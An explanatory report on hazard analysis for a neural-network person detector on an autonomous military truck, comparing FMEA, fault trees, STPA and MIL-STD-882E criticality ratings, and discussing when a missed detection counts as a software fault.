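In this type of FMEA, a team multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number, which can rank a milder failure above a more severe one. On the usual ten-point scales, a failure rated 10 for severity and 2 for each of the other factors scores 40, while one rated 4 for all three scores 64. The truck's team could use the scores to organise its development work, but its hazard record still needs the severity and probability levels from MIL-STD-882E.

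FMEA also tends to consider failures one at a time. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of a helicopter crew who lose their altitude, heading and airspeed displays in poor visibility. Each loss alone may be survivable and so get a low rating, but losing all three could easily cause a crash.

### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree shows which combinations of events could cause an accident. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An analyst puts the accident at the top and works down to the events that could cause it, joining them with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where any one is enough. Events that the analyst does not break down further are called basic events. If the probability of each basic event is known, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident.

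Civil aviation practice leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that a neural network's errors can go in. Because a frozen network is deterministic, it is always right or always wrong about a given picture. What varies is which pictures the camera takes. The probability of failure is therefore the combined frequency of all the pictures the network gets wrong:

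P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which the output is wrong

The probability that a network misses a person depends on the surroundings as well as the network. If the network is more likely to miss people wearing rain ponchos, it will miss more people on a wet base than on a dry one. A team that puts a miss rate in a fault tree should therefore state the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs.

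The top event for the truck is a collision with a person. It happens if someone is in the truck's path AND the truck receives no stop command in time. Suppose someone is in the path once every 100 hours, and the truck has two detectors, either of which can stop it. Each detector misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters (10⁻³ × 10⁻³).

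Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data. These shared misses occur in 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or one in 10,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance in (0.9 × 10⁻³)² = 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, which adds almost nothing. The difference from the fully independent case is large enough to change the hazard's risk level.

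| | Independent misses | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors miss, per encounter | 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Collisions per hour | 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability over a truck's 20,000 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 2 × 10⁻² |
| Probability level | Remote | Probable |
| Risk level | Serious | High |

A third detector with the same gap in its training data would barely improve the right-hand column. Even if only one miss in 1,000 had a shared cause, the two detectors would both miss about two people in a million, twice as many as if their misses were independent.

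The one-in-ten share is an illustration. A real team would have to run both detectors on the same scenes and count how often they miss the same person. Leveson criticises risk assessments for usually assuming that failures are independent without doing this kind of work. That assumption is unlikely to hold for two networks trained on the same pictures. A laser scanner that stops the truck for any solid object would share fewer causes of failure with the camera network, though heavy rain could still affect both.

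### From a system objective to a target for the network

A fault tree can also work in the other direction, from a tolerable accident rate to a target for the network. Pai does this for an aircraft braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images. The calculation has five steps:

1. The safety assessment rates a faulty warning as Minor, because pilots are also watching for signs. That allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
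2. The fault tree gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.
3. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. Ordinary code confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
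4. If p is the chance of a miss in each image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
5. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin.

At that limit, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000.

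The truck's target is stricter because its hazard is Catastrophic. The collision rate must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to remain in the Remote range. With one encounter every 100 hours, the truck can fail to stop in at most 5 of every million encounters. If the truck had a single detector and used the same 6-out-of-12 rule, the network could miss a person in about 7% of images and still meet the target.

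That figure holds only if the images are independent, and they are not. Images taken a fraction of a second apart look alike, so a network that misses a soldier in a poncho in one image will probably miss the same soldier in the next. In the worst case, each miss would last through all 12 images, and the truck would fail to stop in 7 out of 100 encounters, 14,000 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says that engineers may use the model to set requirements but not to verify them. Testers have to use realistic sequences of images and check the system's target as well as the network's, because a team that checked only the rate per image could approve the network and still have a dangerous truck. Pai's model also leaves out false detections and assumes that the camera works perfectly. Even so, the method gives designers a number they can trace back to the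 accident they want to prevent, which is better than choosing an arbitrary target such as 95% accuracy.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

A fault tree contains only the events the analyst thought of. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004 to find hazards that a search for failures would miss. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed".

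Suppose a soldier walks in front of the truck and it stops. The soldier then crouches to pick up a dropped box and disappears below the camera's view. The network correctly detects nobody in the image. After three clear seconds, the control code releases the brakes, as its specification requires, and the truck drives over the soldier. An FMEA of the network's wrong outputs would not reveal this hazard, because the network's output was correct for the image.

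The Army safety office where Mutuel works teaches STPA in four steps:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts ask the people with a stake in the system what they could lose, and identify the hazards that lead to those losses.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For the truck, it would include the supervisor, the control code, the network, the cameras and the brakes.
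3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They look for commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might occur, or why a correct command might not take effect. The results become requirements and test cases.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the truck |
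|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No stop command while a person is in the path |
| The controller gives the command | The truck stops on a railway crossing because of a shadow |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The stop command comes when the truck is already too close |
| A continuous command ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the soldier is crouching |

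The Army office applied STPA to "launched effects", drones that an aircraft releases in flight. It started with the losses that commanders, aircrews, remote operators, maintenance staff, ground troops and noncombatants could each suffer. Mutuel reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several engineering disciplines. The briefing does not say how many interfaces were missing or whether another method would have found them. It also focuses more on the whole system of aircraft, drones and people than on the errors of any neural network. Mutuel concluded that this type of analysis was "not a complete solution" for AI.

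Leveson offers more detailed evidence from an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The official risk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, relying on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development to prevent it. Leveson's group used STPA and found realistic ways for this and every other failure dismissed as improbable to happen. The group also analysed the positioning system of a new naval vessel. The vessel went into service without anyone acting on the results, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like one of the scenarios the group had identified. These cases deserve attention, but they come from the method's inventor, and it is easier to match a scenario to an accident in hindsight.

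The main objection to STPA under MIL-STD-882E is that it produces no probability. The truck's team could use it to identify the case of the crouching soldier and add a low sensor, but they would still need a probability level for the risk matrix. Leveson replies that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system, and suggests rating the strength of the available controls instead. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design. The next strongest are designs that make the cause less likely, followed by measures that detect it and limit the harm, and then training and procedures.

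Yoo and Gregorian (2021) presented a risk matrix that uses the effectiveness of mitigations instead of probability. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, proposes such a matrix as an alternative to the one in MIL-STD-882E. A programme would need formal approval to use the alternative.

This ranking also ignores how often a learned component fails. The truck's network detects a person and prevents the collision, so it would get the same basic rank whether it missed one person in 100 or one in a million. Leveson concedes that the ranking may be too simple and suggests also estimating how thoroughly each control deals with its cause. For a neural network, that estimate is the hard part, and the team again has to measure the miss rate to make it.

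### Which method finds more

The best controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), is small, with 21 students randomly divided into three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers pooled all the software safety requirements the students found and calculated the share from each method.

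| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but still found slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. But the students had little experience of safety analysis, and each group produced a joint list, so the comparison is based on nine lists. Nobody knows how many requirements all three methods missed. Counting requirements also undervalues fault trees, since much of their value lies in calculating how failures combine.

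Other studies disagree. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for use in nuclear plant control systems, reports that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods ignored. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system for vehicles and got similar results. That system is the closest of these to the truck, but it is a single case. The evidence modestly favours STPA for finding requirements, but it comes from studies of control systems in general, and we can learn little from it about neural networks.

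In the student experiment, even the best method found less than half of the pooled requirements, so it makes sense to use more than one. The truck's team could begin with STPA while it is still cheap to move a camera or add a sensor. An FMEA of the network's outputs would then help the team decide which errors to test for, and a fault tree would show how much the second detector contributes. To find situations where the network is likely to fail, the team could add the modified hazard and operability study that McDermid and colleagues describe. In it, analysts consider how the system's picture of its surroundings could differ from what the designers intended, given the limits of the sensors and the characteristics of the network.

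## Assigning a control category and criticality index to a learned function

Once the truck's team has listed its hazards, it has to decide how much control the network has over each one. For a Catastrophic hazard, such as hitting a person, control categories 1 and 2 both give SwCI 1, the strictest index. Category 3 gives SwCI 2, and category 4 gives SwCI 3. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, defines the categories.

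### The network alone commands the brakes

In the first design, ordinary code compares the network's scores with a threshold and commands the brakes directly. Nothing else on the truck can detect a person. Category 1 covers software that controls safety-significant hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention" by anything else. This design meets that definition, and its index is SwCI 1.

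The network does not belong in category 4 as a source of information, even though it only produces scores. The categories apply to "software functionality", and the function here is to detect a person and stop, which takes both the network and the threshold code. Category 4 is also for information that an operator uses, and here the scores go to the threshold code rather than to an operator.

Analysts could disagree about whether the pressure-sensitive bumper, which cuts the drive on contact, puts the function in category 2 instead of category 1. The bumper acts only after the truck has hit someone, so it cannot prevent the mishap, but category 2 includes mechanisms that only mitigate one. The choice doesn't change the index here, because both categories give SwCI 1. It would change the index for a hazard of Critical severity, where category 2 gives SwCI 2.

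### A laser scanner can also stop the truck

The second design adds a laser scanner, run by ordinary code, that stops the truck for any solid object ahead. Category 2 covers software that controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, so the scanner has to detect people early enough for the truck to stop. Suppose the truck travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to brake, plus 2.5 metres if the scanner and brakes take half a second to react, for a total of 7.5 metres. With a 6-metre scanner range, the truck would slow down but still hit the person. A 15-metre range clearly puts the network in category 2, and the index is still SwCI 1.

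Some analysts would choose category 3, which lowers the index to SwCI 2 and removes code analysis from the minimum tasks. Category 3 software issues commands "requiring a control entity to complete the command function", so whether the network fits seems to depend on how the analyst describes its command. If the command is "stop", no other entity has to complete it, and category 3 seems not to apply. But because the truck stops when either detector reports an obstacle, it moves only when both report a clear path. The analyst could therefore describe the network's command as "go", which a separate controller completes only when the scanner also reports a clear path, and the same design would then seem to fit category 3.

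A reviewer should therefore pay less attention to how the analyst describes the command than to the other half of the definition, which requires redundant, independent mechanisms for "each defined hazardous condition". The truck lacks them if the scanner's beam passes above a crouching soldier or if heavy rain blinds both detectors. Category 2 is the safer choice until the team has shown that the truck has these mechanisms for every defined condition.

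The scanner also does not reduce the network's other Catastrophic hazard, in which the truck brakes hard for a shadow and a vehicle behind runs into it, because the scanner can add a stop but not cancel one. For that hazard, the network has as much control as in the first design, so the index is SwCI 1. Since the same network contributes to both hazards, the team has to do the SwCI 1 tasks anyway, and a category 3 rating for the hazard of missed people would not reduce the team's work.

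### The network only alerts a remote operator

In the third design, the network has no connection to the brakes. When it detects a person, it draws a box on the video that an operator watches in a control room, and the operator presses a stop button. Because the network only informs a human, category 4, "Influential", seems to fit. That category would give SwCI 3 and remove the analysis of both design and code.

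The design fits the second definition in category 2, which covers a display that calls for immediate, predetermined action by an operator and whose failure or delay lets the mishap happen. It does not fit category 4, which is for information that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap", because the truck hits the person unless the operator acts. The index is therefore SwCI 1, as it was when the network controlled the brakes.

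An analyst could still argue for category 4 if the operator watches the road constantly and would stop for a person even if no box appeared. The team can test that claim by switching the boxes off and counting how often operators stop the truck in time. The claim is unlikely to hold for an operator who supervises five trucks and looks at a screen only when a box appears.

A note to the category 2 definition is also confusing. It assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the operator to respond, which literally means that the operator never has time to spare. The drafters probably meant the opposite, but the Arnold Engineering Development Complex repeated the sentence unchanged in its 2026 supplement.

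| Design | Best-supported category | Index | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone commands the brakes | 1 | SwCI 1 | Whether the bumper counts (category 2, same index) |
| Laser scanner can also stop the truck | 2 | SwCI 1 | Whether the scanner covers every hazardous condition (category 3, SwCI 2) |
| Network only alerts an operator | 2 | SwCI 1 | Whether the operator would stop without the alert (category 4, SwCI 3) |

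### When the human is a weak safeguard

Rating the third design as category 4 is the most dangerous of these mistakes. The team would do less analysis, and if it left tasks undone, the software's contribution to risk would be recorded as Medium instead of High. The low rating is justified only if the operator can correct the network, which takes time and independent information.

Suppose the network detects a person 20 metres ahead. The truck needs 5 metres to stop, so the brakes must engage within 15 metres, or 3 seconds. If the radio link takes half a second in each direction, the operator has 2 seconds to notice the box, look at the picture, decide and press the button.

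When the network misses a person, no box appears, so the operator has no advice to disagree with. In a related case, where operators approve a machine's choices, Nagy and Miller (2021) write in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that "final approval authority is meaningless" unless operators know how well the algorithm performs under real conditions.

Operators can also come to trust a machine too much. Nagy and Miller list over-reliance as a failure mode, along with distrusting the system, ignoring it and misunderstanding its recommendations, but they do not measure how often any of these happens. Experience on the truck would encourage over-reliance. At the encounter and miss rates in the earlier fault tree, the network would miss a person once in 100,000 hours, so an operator who watched one truck for 2,000 hours a year would see a miss about once in 50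 years.

Human supervision can fail badly. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency with automation. This is one case, and the driver was supervising a car rather than responding to alerts, but the truck's operator would have a similarly dull job.

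The third design would also come under Arnold's rule on human safeguards, which is based on error rates of 0.001 to 0.1 and does not allow a probability below level C. Arnold defines that level as one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. The MIL-STD-882E matrix rates a Catastrophic hazard at level C as High. At Arnold, the complex's commander would have to accept the third design's risk, and staff would have to review it every year.

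Level C is only the lowest rating the rule allows, and the truck could do much worse. Let m be the chance that the network misses a person, u the chance that the operator then fails to notice the person unaided, and e the chance that the operator fails to act on an alert. The chance of failing to stop in one encounter is:

P = m × u + (1 − m) × e

The table uses the same fault-tree rates, so m is 0.001 and a truck has 200 encounters in its life. It assumes the operator never notices anyone without a box, so u is 1. The scanner also misses one person in 1,000, independently of the network.

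| Design | Chance of failing to stop, per encounter | Expected collisions over 200 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone commands the brakes | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Laser scanner can also stop the truck | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |
| Operator responds to alerts, e = 0.001 | About 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Operator responds to alerts, e = 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 20 |

Removing the network's control of the brakes makes the truck more dangerous, because a collision now follows if either the network or the operator fails. Even an operator who noticed every person the network missed would only match the first design, and only at the best error rate in Arnold's range. A much better design would let the network brake and also give the operator a stop button. If the operator caught nine out of ten of the network's misses, the expected number of collisions would fall to 0.02.

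These figures depend on evidence for the network's miss rate. In a conference talk on fault trees, Smith quotes the joint software safety handbook as requiring analysts to set the probability of a software error to 1 unless an analysis or assurance rationale supports a lower value. With m at 1, the formula reduces to u, and the safety of the third design depends entirely on how well an unaided operator watches the road.

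### The Navy proposals for reducing autonomy

Two Navy papers from May 2021 recommend designing learned functions to have less autonomy. The first, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), sets control category 3 as the goal for any software that could cause a Catastrophic mishap and that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information. Nagy and Sivapragasam reason that SwCI 1 adds code-level analysis, which a team probably could not complete for a learned function.

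Their method adds three columns to the functional hazard analysis, the table in which analysts record each function's severity, category and index:

1. **Is it an "AI Type" of function?** A function scores one point if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and one point if the training examples are only a sample of everything it could meet. A score of 1 or more qualifies. The truck's network scores at least 1, because no collection of pictures covers every possible scene. The team also names the algorithm and checks whether it has enough data to train it.
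2. **Does the function need AI?** The team explains why traditional code could not do the job, perhaps after dividing the problem into simpler cases.
3. **Does it need to be autonomous?** The team records whether a human or conventional technology could check the function. If neither could, it documents the function's weaknesses, where the training data came from and whether outsiders will review them.

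For the truck, the third column would lead the team to consider the laser scanner early, while adding one is still cheap. But the method treats a human and conventional hardware as equal checks, although on the figures above the scanner is at least a thousand times better than the alert-only operator. Nagy and Sivapragasam developed the columns on a fictional system, two robots that deliver hazardous packages, and had not finished building it. Their paper shows that analysts can fill in the table, but offers no evidence that doing so makes a system safer.

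Nagy and Miller use the same robots to study how people and machines can share work. Their method, interdependence analysis, breaks a mission into small tasks and rates how well the machine or a human could do each one, from green (fully capable) to red (incapable). Analysts then ask whether the human can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else. For instance, when a robot's vision network identifies the recipient of a package, a user checks the identity on screen and can cancel the delivery. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, which may have to operate with the risk.

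For the truck's third design, this analysis would show that the operator can direct the truck with the stop button but cannot observe a miss, because the picture has no box both when the road is empty and when the system misses a person.

The paper's case for adding the human is less convincing. Nagy and Miller argue that human involvement lowers a function's criticality, so evaluators no longer need a code check that is impractical for machine learning. But being impractical does not make the check unnecessary, and a human who lacks time or information does not replace it. They also suggest that training can address operator errors, although MIL-STD-882E ranks training among the least effective ways to reduce risk.

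Moving a function from SwCI 1 to SwCI 2 may not reduce the required work either. Arnold relabels Serious software risk as High and assigns tasks by risk level, so the function still needs code analysis there.

### Whether learned components need their own index

The Air Force's 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F and the ENG 1410 course support a separate criticality index for AI, but the course slides by DeLuca and Vega do not show the index. Army safety slides on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also call for a risk approach for AI that defines its level of autonomy, criticality index and rigor tasks.

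Nagy and Sivapragasam take the opposite view on the rating, even though they want new tasks. They found that severity, control category and index do "not change" when a function uses AI, and that the existing process has no gaps in identifying which functions matter for safety. The truck example supports their view, because a person in the truck's path is in the same danger whether a neural network or a hand-written program fails to command the brakes.

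The main argument for a separate index is that a learned function can be wrong even when everyone has done their work properly. The slides for the Navy paper *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA) of Artificial Intelligence/Machine* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) compare an AI system to a trained person, whom others expect to succeed "most of the time", and note that the comparison does not apply to traditional code. Two networks with equal control may also have tasks of very different difficulty. Reading a few standard signs inside a warehouse is much easier than detecting people outdoors in any weather, but both get SwCI 1 if an error could kill someone and nothing else could intervene.

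The notes to the current categories refer to complexity as well as control, and the note to category 2 mentions "no parallel processing". Neural networks usually run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, so an analyst who reads the note literally might put every neural network in category 1. The note was probably aimed at programs with interacting parts, and a revision should clarify it.

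A separate index could also bring back the confusion between autonomy and risk. Mutuel presents a six-level scale that runs from AI that assists a human, through human-AI teams, to AI decisions that a human can or cannot override. The truck's alert-only design would be near the bottom of that scale, and a truck that brakes by itself but has an operator with a stop button would be near the top. An index based on such a scale would rate the second truck as riskier, although it is safer on the figures above.

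The better case is for keeping the present categories and changing the tasks for each index. The difference between the warehouse signs and the people outdoors affects how much data and testing a team needs, and new tasks can set those requirements without a second rating scale. Programmes would also avoid arguing about whether a borderline algorithm counts as AI. For any design that relies on a human, the hazard record should state how many seconds the operator has and what the operator can see when the network is wrong.

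## Deciding whether a wrong output is a software fault

During a trial on the base, a mechanic crouches in the road to look under a parked trailer, in full view of the truck's camera. The network gives the mechanic a low score, so the threshold code issues no stop command, and a supervisor has to stop the truck. The recordings show that every line of code ran exactly as written. The safety team has to decide whether to open a defect report.

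### Fault, error and failure

MIL-STD-882E uses the words "fault" and "failure" but defines neither. The usual definitions in dependability engineering come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004):

- A **failure** happens when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. The network failed when it did not report the mechanic.
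- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Here it is the low score in the computer's memory.
- A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It can lie dormant for years until something activates it, such as a crouching mechanic.

The miss is a failure by these definitions, and the team is arguing about its cause. The word "adjudged" matters because somebody has to decide how far back to look for that cause. Whether there was a failure also depends on which system the team is discussing. If a laser scanner had stopped the truck, the network would still have failed, but the truck would not have.

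Other fields use the words differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a vocabulary in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is its result in the software. Usage also varies in research on bugs in learned software. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) counts bad performance as a failure, and *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts an output that does not meet the expected outcome as one. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) adds that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug. All three can be right, because a network can fail even if nobody made a mistake in the code.

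### The argument that there is no fault

If a network was required to detect 99.9% of the people in an agreed set of test pictures, and it passed, one miss does not violate that requirement. MIL-STD-882E describes the level-of-rigor tasks as a way to gain confidence that software will perform as specified, so a developer could argue that the software has done so and there is nothing to report.

Avižienis and colleagues had already defined service failure to include cases where the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". The truck's function is to stop for people, whatever percentage the contract specifies. The Department of Defense likewise defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure to operate "or incorrect operation" leads directly to a severe mishap, with no exception for code that meets its specification.

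US road regulators have treated a driving system's behaviour as a safety defect even though the software did what its developers intended. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the recall of a system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

### A fault in the data, the training or the requirements

In an early and influential paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the first edition of the road-vehicle standard, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electronics. They found that learned components have their own types of fault, in the network structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. These faults cause an ordinary failure, a wrong output for some input, so they concluded that the standard's existing approach to failure analysis still applies.

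These three places match the three kinds of error in machine-learning theory. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this sense of "error" from the one used in dependability.

| Where the fault lies | Matching error in learning theory | How it could cause the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the network | Approximation error: even the best possible weights fall short of the ideal | The network shrinks each picture until a crouching person is a few dots |
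| Training set | Estimation error: the pictures are only a sample of what the truck will meet | Almost nobody in the pictures is crouching |
| Learning algorithm | Optimisation error: training ends on worse weights than the pictures allow | The engineers stopped training too early |

The team can test these explanations. It could check the training set by training five networks on the old pictures and five on a set with more crouching people. If the first five all miss the mechanic and the second five all detect the mechanic, the gap in the data is a convincing explanation. If two of the first five detect the mechanic, chance in training also played a part.

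It is harder to establish that a missing requirement is the fault. The team could add "detect people who are crouching", but that would not cover someone lying under the trailer or carrying a mattress. Salay and colleagues argue that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify completely, because people learn such categories partly from examples. They suggest partial specifications, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. That rule would remove some false alarms but would not help the system detect the mechanic.

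They also checked the software techniques that ISO 26262 recommends or lists. Of the 34 for individual components, about 40% cannot be applied to a learned one. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a set of weights. They concluded that a learned component will have some error rate and will periodically fail, and that the standard should set different requirements for functions nobody can fully specify. So they accepted both that training can contain faults and that some misses will remain after engineers remove the faults they can find.

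### A performance limitation, like a sensor's

Engineers know that every sensor has limits and design the vehicle around them, so they don't file a defect report each time a radar pulse fails to return. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) extends this idea to automotive perception software. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies" (gaps in the specification or limits in performance) and excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. A limit causes harm when a triggering condition exposes it. For the truck, the limit is the network's poor performance on low, folded shapes, and the triggering condition is the crouching mechanic.

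ISO 21448 groups missing requirements with performance limits, while programming mistakes fall under ISO 26262. The boundary is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between the two standards by root cause and finds some that involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. Calibration that drifts with age could fall under either standard.

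Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, agree that a learned component can give a wrong output even when its design and development were faultless. In one of their proposed designs, however, they treat the wrong output as a component failure, so that three or more diverse networks can compensate for one another's errors. As with the two detectors in the earlier fault tree, this redundancy works only if the networks rarely miss the same person.

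ISO/PAS 8800, a newer automotive document, adds guidance for AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says that it complements the two older standards and that developers should use insufficiencies found in operation when they write AI safety requirements. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ordinary code stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. On the truck, that would put the threshold code under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

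*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that engineers blame machine learning for too much. Much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. A hand-written person detector could easily miss the mechanic too. This is a good reason to judge both kinds of detector by the same standard, though a programmer can read the hand-written code to find out why it failed.

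Calling a miss a limitation can become an excuse. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that presenting such errors as inevitable can make it harder to assign blame. Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event.

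### What each answer changes

| The team's answer | Problem report | Correction | How the team states the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Closed without action | None | All rigor tasks complete |
| Fault in the data, training or requirements | Open until a repaired network passes its tests | Better data or requirements, then retraining | Rigor tasks, plus a risk level for the open defect |
| Performance limitation | Grouped with similar misses | Another sensor, a lower speed or a restricted area | A probability for a stated operational profile |

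A wrong output has to go into the hazard record even if the team decides it is not a software fault and closes the report as "works as designed". Unlike ISO 26262, MIL-STD-882E does not define hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. It requires the programme to document every software contribution to system risk, and if field experience shows that a risk is higher than previously thought, an official has to accept the revised risk.

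Treating every miss as a defect also causes a problem, because on a truck where only the network can command a stop, the programme would always have a High defect open. The standard's example criteria would rate the defect High because no independent safeguard remains to prevent a death. Every network will eventually miss someone, so there would always be such a defect.

Treating every miss as part of an expected rate is worse, because an average can hide a pattern. Suppose one encounter in 500 involves a crouching person, and the network misses half of these people but never misses anyone standing. Its overall miss rate is then one in 1,000, the figure in the earlier fault tree. A mechanic who often crouches near trucks would be in far more danger than the overall rate would indicate.

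When the target failure rate is very low, even one miss may also be too many to attribute to chance. The truck's target is at most 5 failures to stop per million encounters. Fifty trucks with 200 encounters each over their whole service would have 10,000 encounters, so the expected number of failures at the target rate is 0.05. If one happens, the true rate is probably above the target, and the team should investigate instead of calling it bad luck.

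The US road regulator also looks for patterns and, according to Koopman and Widen, can treat a problem as a safety defect when it can link the problem to a pattern of losses. One recall followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, although nobody had identified a single reproducible defect in the recalled vehicles' behaviour. The truck's team could similarly investigate every miss, open a defect report if it finds a cause or a pattern, and classify a miss as a limitation only if it finds neither and the hazard's probability already allows for the miss.

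The team can complete the tasks and also measure a miss rate for the hazard. Khlaaf objects to hardware-style failure rates because software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure. This is true of the network, but, as Pai argued, a probability can still describe how often the camera takes pictures that the network gets wrong. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that functional safety standards do not allow software requirements with an explicit probability of failure. MIL-STD-882E is less strict. It says that an assessment of software risk cannot rely solely on severity and probability, so the team can still use a probability as part of the assessment.

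Under the automotive approach, a team needs a target error rate before it can judge whether a limitation is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The truck's team has a target from its fault tree, but a team without one could call any miss rate a limitation.

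### Why retraining is a risky repair

A programmer who corrects one line of code can usually work out which other functions depend on it, but retraining a network can change every weight, including those that helped it detect standing people. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different network even from the same pictures, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

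Suppose the old network misses 10 of the 10,000 people in the test pictures. After retraining with more crouching people, it detects seven of those 10 but misses five people it used to detect. The network looks better because total misses fall from 10 to eight, but the truck is now a danger to people like those five, for whom it would previously have stopped. The team should compare which people each network misses, as well as the totals. Morikawa and Matsubara go further and conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because developers cannot trace the effects of the change in detail.

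If the team treats the miss as a performance limitation, it can keep the network unchanged. The possible measures in ISO 21448 include modifying the system and restricting its function. The team could add a low laser scanner or make the truck drive very slowly past parked trailers. These changes are easier to analyse than new weights, and they would also help protect other people near the ground whom the network misses.

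### Five meanings of nondeterminism

Engineers often call machine learning "nondeterministic", and Khlaaf gives this as a reason why hardware techniques do not suit it. The word covers at least five different things, and only some of them affect the truck.

| What people mean | Does it affect a network with frozen weights? | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a different network each time | Only when the team retrains | Evidence about one version carries over to the next |
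| Processors round numbers differently | Yes, usually slightly | Results from a laboratory computer hold on the truck |
| A language model chooses its words partly at random | Not this network | A test that passes once will pass again |
| The network keeps learning in service | No | The software in use is the software the team tested |
| Nobody can predict the output for a new picture | Yes | Engineers can tell from the design how the software will behave |

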